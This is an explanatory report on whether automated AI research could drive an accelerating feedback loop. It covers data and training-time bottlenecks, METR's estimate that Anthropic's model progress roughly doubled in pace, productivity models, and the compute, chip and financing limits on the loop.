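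Davidson also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and models that need many examples to learn may work less well with the new design than with the old one. The AI could write its own tutorials and sample programs, but that would take time and compute.

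Davidson argues that neither problem would stop acceleration, because each makes every step harder by about the same amount. If three steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each step is still shorter than the one before. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, and a Forethought podcast from November 2026 presents the same view.

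This argument depends on the handicap staying constant. In a typical run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, each early doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, so a handicap that grew by 4% with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. Davidson gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, but no measurements. However, data in some fields has been approaching the level of human experts for a while, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

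#### Buying data and building environments

AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer. By some guesses, they also use about 20% of their compute to generate data. Davidson expects this spending to overcome the shortage, but some data suppliers are less confident. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training environments, told the site that a lack of human experts severely limits production. For example, building an environment that teaches a model to resist malicious instructions requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few top ones. Recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

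*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (Reed, 2026) makes the fullest case that purchased data and simulations would fall short. It cites an account by Mechanize, one of the suppliers, of an engineer spending a week building an environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. If gains from reinforcement learning spread readily from one skill to another, companies wouldn't need to fix weaknesses one at a time.

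Reed argues that for most jobs, the internet holds commentary about the work but no record of someone doing it. Training on such text is like teaching a chess program from match reports instead of games. Algorithms that can learn from fewer examples don't help if there are none. Programming is the main exception, because the code people have put online is the work itself.

Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because AI inside a data centre may be unable to tell whether it is really improving. Maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. In business, the missing information may not exist until customers choose between products. An isolated AI could therefore keep improving on its own tests without becoming more useful in the real world.

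Davidson replies that a learning method generalises much more widely than a model trained with it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method works for both games, and the transformer, which researchers designed for text, also works for images and sound. AI researchers could develop a method that learns from few examples on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and then apply it to real jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

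Much of this dispute is about what happens after AI has mastered AI research. Reed argues that automated research wouldn't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. That could be true even if AI research itself accelerated rapidly. AI companies have unusually good data on AI research because they can observe their own. However, Reed told Transformer that data would also delay the automation of research, because skills such as coordinating dozens of projects or running a huge computing cluster take real experience to learn. Davidson partly agrees. If training on one research skill does little to improve the others, companies may have to create training data for most of the work before the feedback loop can start.

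Outside AI research, feedback can be slow however clever the learner is. Biologists must wait for cells to grow and patients to respond, and testing whether a drug slows ageing could take decades. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, whereas developers of self-driving cars have needed decades, partly because safety limits how fast they can test. A software-only loop could run without solving the problems in these fields, but its gains would reach them much later.

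### Time for training

Each full round of the loop includes a training run, which can take three months or more. Suppose researchers need six months to find the improvements for the next model, and each new model halves the research time. Without training, the rounds would take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into a year.

If each round also requires three months of training, the rounds take 9, 6, 4.5 and 3.75 months, and only four fit into the first two years. No round can take less than three months, so the company never completes more than four a year. If each round doubles the quality of its software, progress can't exceed 16-fold a year, however fast the research becomes.

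With one-month training runs, 12 rounds fit into the first two years, and the maximum rises to 12 doublings a year, or about 4,000-fold. If the runs also halve in length each round, starting at 3 months, this maximum disappears, and infinitely many rounds fit into 18 months, 50% longer than they would take without training.

A fixed training time limits the number of rounds in a given period, but it doesn't limit the gain from each one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that growth can stay faster than exponential even when this time is constant. For example, if each round adds the square of the current level of software, a level of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in a year of three-month rounds. The gain per round rises from twofold to 43-fold in this example, but there is no guarantee that real research would work this way.

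Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would instead multiply capability by a roughly constant factor. In that case, an explosion would begin with progress speeding up as AI replaced slow human work and shortened the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would continue at a steady exponential rate, much faster than today's, and then level off as the software approached its limits. The acceleration could end long before AI reached those limits, but a constant tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of progress at today's pace every year.

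#### Shorter runs and fewer of them

A company can use efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates that retraining makes acceleration take only about 20% longer. Without retraining, software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, it has to double about six times, because one doubling goes into halving the length of the training run.

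A simulation in the same research note gives a much larger delay. It starts with fully automated research and software that doubles every two to six weeks, and ends when the equations reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
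| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The 20% estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as AI takes over more of the research, whereas the simulation assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. The simulation also allocates half the compute to continuous retraining, which leaves less for research. Sudden automation doesn't necessarily mean a faster explosion, because the company would begin with training runs suited to the old pace of research.

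Companies can improve a model without training a new one from scratch, by repeatedly post-training it, writing better scaffolding or making it cheaper to run. Some of these gains are available almost immediately. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much such methods can achieve. Ord doubts that the fastest improvement loops could continue for long on their own. An AI agent might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but the improvements would probably soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same.

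Adding researchers or chips can't eliminate all the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that many calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or other technical advances, and a software-only loop can't count on faster chips.

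Better ways of dividing up research would raise the limit Trammell describes on how much of it can happen at once. If that limit rose too slowly to sustain acceleration, progress could still settle at a higher, constant growth rate. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to find the team size at which extra agents stop helping.

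Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long their training runs take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Companies already have this information. Steadily falling times would show that the loop was getting faster, and a plateau would suggest that it was nearing its maximum speed.

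## What measurements inside AI companies show

AI companies have records that could show whether a feedback loop has started, and in 2026 some of them began to publish parts of these. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high.

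When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute going to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been at most 1% at the start of that period. Measured by compute, AI labour was therefore a tiny part of OpenAI's research budget until very recently.

### How well AI does parts of the research

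Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The test has a fixed goal, and a timer is enough to score the result.

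A model's ability to decide what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but the 64% doesn't mean that the best model has better judgement than the staff, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had made poor choices.

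In a longer experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, a small example of why researchers worry about relying on cheap experiments.

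In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely.

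There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In METR's own survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR 2026). Speed and value can differ this way because people can finish a task much faster even if it isn't worth much.

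### Why eight times as much code isn't eight times as much research

Researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to colleagues. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated how much an eightfold increase in code could raise a researcher's total output. The simplest version of the calculation is:

research output = (code output)^c × (other output)^(1−c)

The exponent *c* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at one half. If AI helps only with coding, research output rises to about 2.8 times its previous level (the square root of eight).

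This formula assumes a particular relationship between coding and other work, but Kwa finds that the result barely changes under other assumptions. In the table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's work.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
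| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If extra code is little use without more thinking, researchers will move their time out of coding. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects almost cancel out at an eightfold increase. If code could not replace other work at all (σ = 0), code output could at most have doubled.

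The bigger uncertainty is whether each line of code is as useful as before. In an early 2025 METR trial, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, the real increase in code output is 4.4-fold. Kwa also assumes that AI helps less with important code, and on both assumptions research output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as a web page nobody would have built by hand to view results. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help with tasks other than coding.

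Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic's overall progress would speed up by less, since research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this formula, a 2.8-fold increase in labour makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take a 3.5-fold increase in labour.

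### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later in the year, METR examined the overall pace directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

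METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence for the speedup is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
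|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

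METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first rise in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

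#### What Anthropic withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to the report, it removed this evidence to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR reports finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't see the analysis behind that finding or METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

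Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Anthropic's public account was slightly more reassuring than its private one. In August 2026, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unpublished version gave a central estimate slightly under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

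The difference matters because a doubling triggers consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

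Anthropic may have caught up with a change that OpenAI made earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), LessWrong user nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI systems doing research, because coding agents were still too weak. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's later speedup could be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning.

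This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4. If OpenAI's models had already sped up, including them makes the earlier period look faster and the later rise smaller. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR thinks AI has since become the main cause, but the evidence for that change is among the material Anthropic removed.

A delayed benefit from reinforcement learning should speed up progress once, after which it continues along a new straight line. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of scores from a single company is too little data to tell these two explanations apart.

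Mythos, a new and larger family of models, makes METR's graph of Anthropic's progress harder to interpret. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits the data well. That is a smaller speedup than METR's main estimate. METR's assessment rules out a jump with no lasting change in pace.

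### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts METR's central estimate and works out what it requires. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. The calculation has four steps:

- Better software and more training compute both raise capability. If overall progress doubles without faster growth in training compute, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
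- Finding software improvements takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI must keep adding labour just to maintain the new pace. This raises the requirement to about 10 times.
- The result means that researchers are working as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. It doesn't mean that each has become a team of ten, since ten people get in each other's way.

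Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. A simple extrapolation from that figure, which assumes that each speed-up causes the next, leads to superintelligence within a year.

The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the data on code. In Kwa's formula, if researchers spend half their time coding, research output rises tenfold only when the increases in code output and other output, each expressed as a multiple of its old level, multiply to 100. Even if code output had doubled again since the second quarter, to 16 times its old level, other work would have to be about six times as fast. Either AI now also greatly speeds up thinking, planning and interpreting results, or the tenfold figure is too high.

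A smaller acceleration would remove most of the conflict. If Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4, the first two steps of Cotra's calculation imply about 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour, which is close to Kwa's estimate. Allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find would raise this a little. METR's wide range therefore includes both a modest benefit from coding agents and a transformation of the whole research process.

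Some people who follow AI closely had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz sees the surprise as a sign that forecasters had been too cautious, since both companies had been describing rapid acceleration for months. But most of the evidence that would confirm those descriptions remains private.

### What the loop needs to sustain itself

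AI can double the pace of research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues express the difference through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one of its inputs rises by 1%. Their main condition multiplies three of them:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

The first elasticity, the return to research, is *r*. The second measures how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and the third measures how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient. A high value for one elasticity can make up for a low value for another, but if any of them falls towards zero, the loop stops accelerating.

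Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's data suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to its capabilities index. For progress to keep its pace, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at around 9% per point, based on engineers' reports of their own productivity since coding agents arrived. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about 47%, less than the 100% needed for the loop to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The loop still speeds up progress. Cunningham and colleagues add that the effect has been growing and could pass the threshold soon.

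The 15% threshold is uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's guess for the whole of training, while research inputs only triple, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and an effect of 9% would exceed it. But research inputs may have grown faster than threefold, as OpenAI's rapidly growing use of coding models suggests, and that would raise the threshold.

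Spending on AI labour gives another way to estimate the second elasticity. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, each input's share shows how much research depends on that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that one more point on the index makes AI labour about 15–30% more productive. For that gain to raise research overall by 15%, inference would have to take at least half of the research budget if the gain is 30%, and more than the whole budget if it is 15%. Companies don't publish this share. The productivity range is also old and combines two studies, so this is only a rough guide to how close companies are to that threshold.

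#### Whether METR's later data change the result

Cunningham and colleagues published their calculation in September, before METR's assessment. METR's main trend for Anthropic is about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of the graph. If research effort rose by 15% for every point, 29 points would make it about 58 times as large. Cotra's tenfold increase in labour is about 8% per point, even if it all came within that year.

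Experiments still limit what the extra labour can achieve. If they matter as much as labour, ten times the labour gives only about three times the research effort, or 4% per point, which is below even the 7% threshold. This comparison assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth the same as a point on Epoch's, which may be wrong. An average over a year could also hide a stronger effect in the latest months. METR's data therefore add much more support to the claim that AI is speeding up research than to the claim that the loop can already sustain itself.

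Anthropic is more optimistic about compounding. It argues that acceleration would still compound even if Claude never became good at choosing research directions, because people could spend all their time on that small part of the work while Claude did the rest. People would steer more research this way, but if they kept the same few percent of the tasks, their time would eventually limit progress. Anthropic itself expects human review of code to become a bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

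### Gains on checkable tasks and gains elsewhere

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it do valuable work across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. Progress could therefore speed up in programming, parts of mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while AI's usefulness elsewhere grows much more slowly.

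Broad capabilities can also accelerate only if better algorithms keep raising them. Cunningham and colleagues add a term to their condition for whether this effect grows or shrinks as software improves. The effect might shrink if existing methods can make AI better than people at improving algorithms while a lack of data limits AI in other jobs.

Even within model training, AI will probably help most where results are quick to check, such as making models faster to run. New model designs take much longer to evaluate, so slow progress on them could end a period of rapid growth.

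METR's estimate has the same limitation, because the AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. Anthropic's models are also reaching the top scores on more of the index's benchmarks. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure in public models as those abilities improved. If the remaining tests mostly cover easily checked work, an acceleration in narrow capabilities will look broader than it is.

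### The supply of chips kept growing

All these measurements come from companies that were adding hardware. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but training compute was still growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

Kwa's figures give a rough idea of how much compute growth contributes. If compute triples every year and has an exponent of 0.45, it multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research effort would rise about fivefold, with AI contributing a factor of 2 and the extra compute a factor of about 2.5. A company with a fixed stock of chips would get only the factor of 2 from AI, so the pace METR measured is a poor forecast of what Anthropic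 could do without new hardware.

Hardware growth can also be part of a separate feedback loop. In a fuller version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI earns more money, which a company spends on chips and data to build still more capable AI. A software loop too weak to sustain itself could keep accelerating with help from this economic loop. For now, revenue covers only part of AI companies' spending, and much of the money comes from investors who expect future models to be worth far more.

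## What computing hardware costs, and the slower loop through chip production

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth in compute spending at about fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A software-only singularity would not need this growth, but while spending continues to grow, hardware adds to any progress from the software loop and can form feedback loops of its own.

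### What the money buys

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI spreads the upfront cost over the life of the equipment and estimates a total annual cost, including operation, of $8.5 billion, or $8.5 million per megawatt. Servers, which hold the chips, account for 60% of that total, and operating costs, including electricity, for only about a tenth.

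Chip prices depend heavily on who designs the chip. In Epoch AI's sales data for 2024, an Nvidia H100 cost about $25,000, while Google's TPU v6e cost about $4,000 and had over 90% of the H100's computing power. Google designs its own chips, so it avoids most of Nvidia's profit margin. Most developers can't do this, and Nvidia chips still supply over 60% of the world's AI compute.

A chip also needs a server, a network, a building, cooling and a power supply. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which serves Anthropic, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At $8.5 million per megawatt a year, the 1.1-gigawatt site costs about $1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, including equipment and operation.

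This figure gives a rough price for a training run. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, training Grok 4 would take about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $500 million. Finishing in three months would require about 160,000 chips, less than a quarter of New Carlisle's capacity.

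Developers rent much of their capacity, so they also pay the owner's profit. Anthropic's current spending would pay for nearly five gigawatts at the owner's cost, but it buys less at rental prices.

### How fast the supply grows

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, goes on sale. The 3.3-fold annual growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite is an older estimate that includes the 2023 surge.

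Individual suppliers can expand much faster than the average. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The chips were also about 20% more powerful on average, so their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of two million H100s. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosures that the company's data centres had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in total around the end of 2025.

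#### Why capacity for agents grew faster

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity, measured by how many arithmetic operations its chips can do, grew 2.6-fold. But to produce each token, a chip must also read the model's parameters and the stored record of everything the agent has processed so far. This record becomes very large during long tasks, and the chip's arithmetic units are often idle while data arrive from memory.

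The number of agents a chip can run depends heavily on how much memory it has and how fast it can read that memory and exchange data with other chips. Newer chips have improved more in these respects than in arithmetic. The gain in agent capacity per unit of arithmetic is about 1.8 times (4.6 divided by 2.6).

In the feedback loop, inference compute determines how many automated researchers can run at once. New hardware has recently raised that number faster than it has raised the possible size of training runs, which depend more on arithmetic speed than inference does. If automated researchers also need to run large experiments, many of the extra agents may have little to do.

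### Memory, power and money

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that all the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents if they used efficient open models. This difference comes from model design, so software can do a lot to relieve a memory shortage.

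Power is harder to replace. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven, according to Epoch AI's page on Ben Cottier's work. At those rates, computing capacity per watt at the largest sites improves by about 40% a year, and the rest of the growth requires more electricity. Electricity is a small part of the total cost, so companies can afford to pay more for it, but they have trouble getting enough of it in one place.

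The need for so much power favours large countries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Within the United States, companies plan to build in states such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles.

Even with all this construction, demand for compute exceeds supply. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand even at record spending, partly because some of the money goes towards leases and power contracts for future capacity. As computing gets cheaper, people use so much more of it that total spending keeps rising. Epoch AI expects a severe shortage to raise the price of the best models, push everyday users towards smaller ones and make companies work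 harder on serving models efficiently. A hardware shortage would then shift more research effort to software.

The largest cloud companies pay for most of the new data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that these companies' capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI also expected the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at the same rate.

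In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest developers were planning projects that would cost far more than their profits. AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn, which makes raising money by selling shares more expensive.

In the longer term, the size of the economy limits how much can be spent on hardware. The cloud companies' capital spending quadrupled in the three years after GPT-4's release. If it quadrupled every three years from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $16 trillion in 2033, about half of what the American economy produces in a year today. Spending could grow that much only if AI were making the economy much larger.

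### What slower compute growth would do

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the chip supply now grows about 2.5-fold a year. Developers can sustain this for a while by using more of their chips for training or by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips, since most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier models. But a developer that started with a tenth of the world's compute and quadrupled its own each year, while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold, would own all of it within five years.

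The effect of a slowdown depends on whether software progress requires compute to keep growing. Tadepalli's figures for METR's time horizon (a doubling every 131 days, with about 46% of the growth from software) allow a simple estimate of what would happen if training compute grew only as fast as the chip supply, or stopped growing.

| Growth in training compute | Doubling time if software keeps its pace | Doubling time if software slows in proportion |
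|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 131 days | 131 days |
| 2.5 times a year | 171 days | 230 days |
| None | 285 days | Progress stops |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take the view behind the last column in their 2025 work with METR on compute slowdowns. In their model, companies improve algorithms by spending compute on research, so the time horizon grows in proportion to compute growth. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, so the model can't be evidence against one.

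If software doesn't depend on compute growth in this way, AI could make up for the slowdown. Software would have to improve about 1.5 times as fast to compensate for training compute growing 2.5-fold instead of fivefold, and about 2.2 times as fast to compensate for no growth at all. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's software progress has recently sped up two to three times, which would be enough, but Anthropic was also adding chips during that period.

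### The loops that include hardware

AI can help design better chips, help manufacture more of them, and earn the money to pay for both. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguish three possible intelligence explosions by the feedback loops involved. A software intelligence explosion involves only better software, an AI-technology explosion adds better chips, and a full-stack explosion adds chip production as well.

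Forethought gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI can do the work.

| Loop | Usual time before a gain can be used | Odds of sustaining acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Days to months | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Years | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% |

Forethought considers the slower loops more likely than the software loop to produce accelerating progress, and acceleration more likely still if all three loops run together. A loop that takes years to complete can still accelerate if each round brings a large enough gain, and chip research has historically run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other research. These odds are about which loops could keep going, not which would start first. They are also judgements, and a single number for chip production has to cover everything from mining to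 building factories.

#### Better chips

This loop is slow because manufacturing and construction take years, which Chan and colleagues contrast with the speed of software. A new chip design can often use existing factories, which saves some of that time.

The loop already operates in a weak form. Google has used AlphaChip, a reinforcement learning system from DeepMind, to arrange components on several generations of its TPUs, and it trains later AI models on those chips. However, layout is only one of many steps in chip design, and engineers still direct the process. Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI has shortened the development of a new chip generation.

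#### More chips

To expand chip production, AI would have to speed up work in factories, power plants and building sites. Software could help with planning and finding faults on existing production lines, which might bring results fairly soon. New factories take years to build, and AI could replace the people who build them only by controlling capable robots. The evidence for this loop is the weakest of the three. Chip output is growing quickly, but the sales figures measure what companies ordered, not any contribution from AI.

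#### More money

The easiest loop to see is the one through revenue, in which income from better models pays for more chips. The delay is short when another company has capacity to rent out, and long when someone must first build a data centre. Investors can shorten the delay by paying for chips before the revenue arrives.

This loop requires customers but not automated AI research, so it could continue even if that research stalled. It could also fail while the research was going well, if customers or investors lost interest. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and broader economic growth as possible limits on the loop.

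### How two weak loops can accelerate together

Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that the amount of AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by the computing power of the chips. If *r* is 0.6 for each kind of research, software and chips both become about 1.5 times as efficient (2^0.6) each time cumulative research doubles.

If only software improves, AI labour grows by a factor of 1.5 while the next doubling requires twice as much research. That doubling takes about 1.3 times as long as the one before (2/1.5), so progress slows. The result is the same if only the chips improve. If both improve, AI labour grows by a factor of 2.3, and the next doubling takes 87% as long as the one before.

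| Doubling of cumulative research | Only software or only chips improve | Both improve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 15.8 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 20.9 months | 9.1 months |
| Fourth | 27.6 months | 7.9 months |

Under these assumptions, progress accelerates whenever the two values of *r* add up to more than 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models falls to about 0.6 when the stock of chips is fixed. On that estimate, software progress would slow down by itself, but a hardware *r* of just over 0.4 would be enough to make it accelerate. The example leaves out the extra experiments that more computing power would allow.

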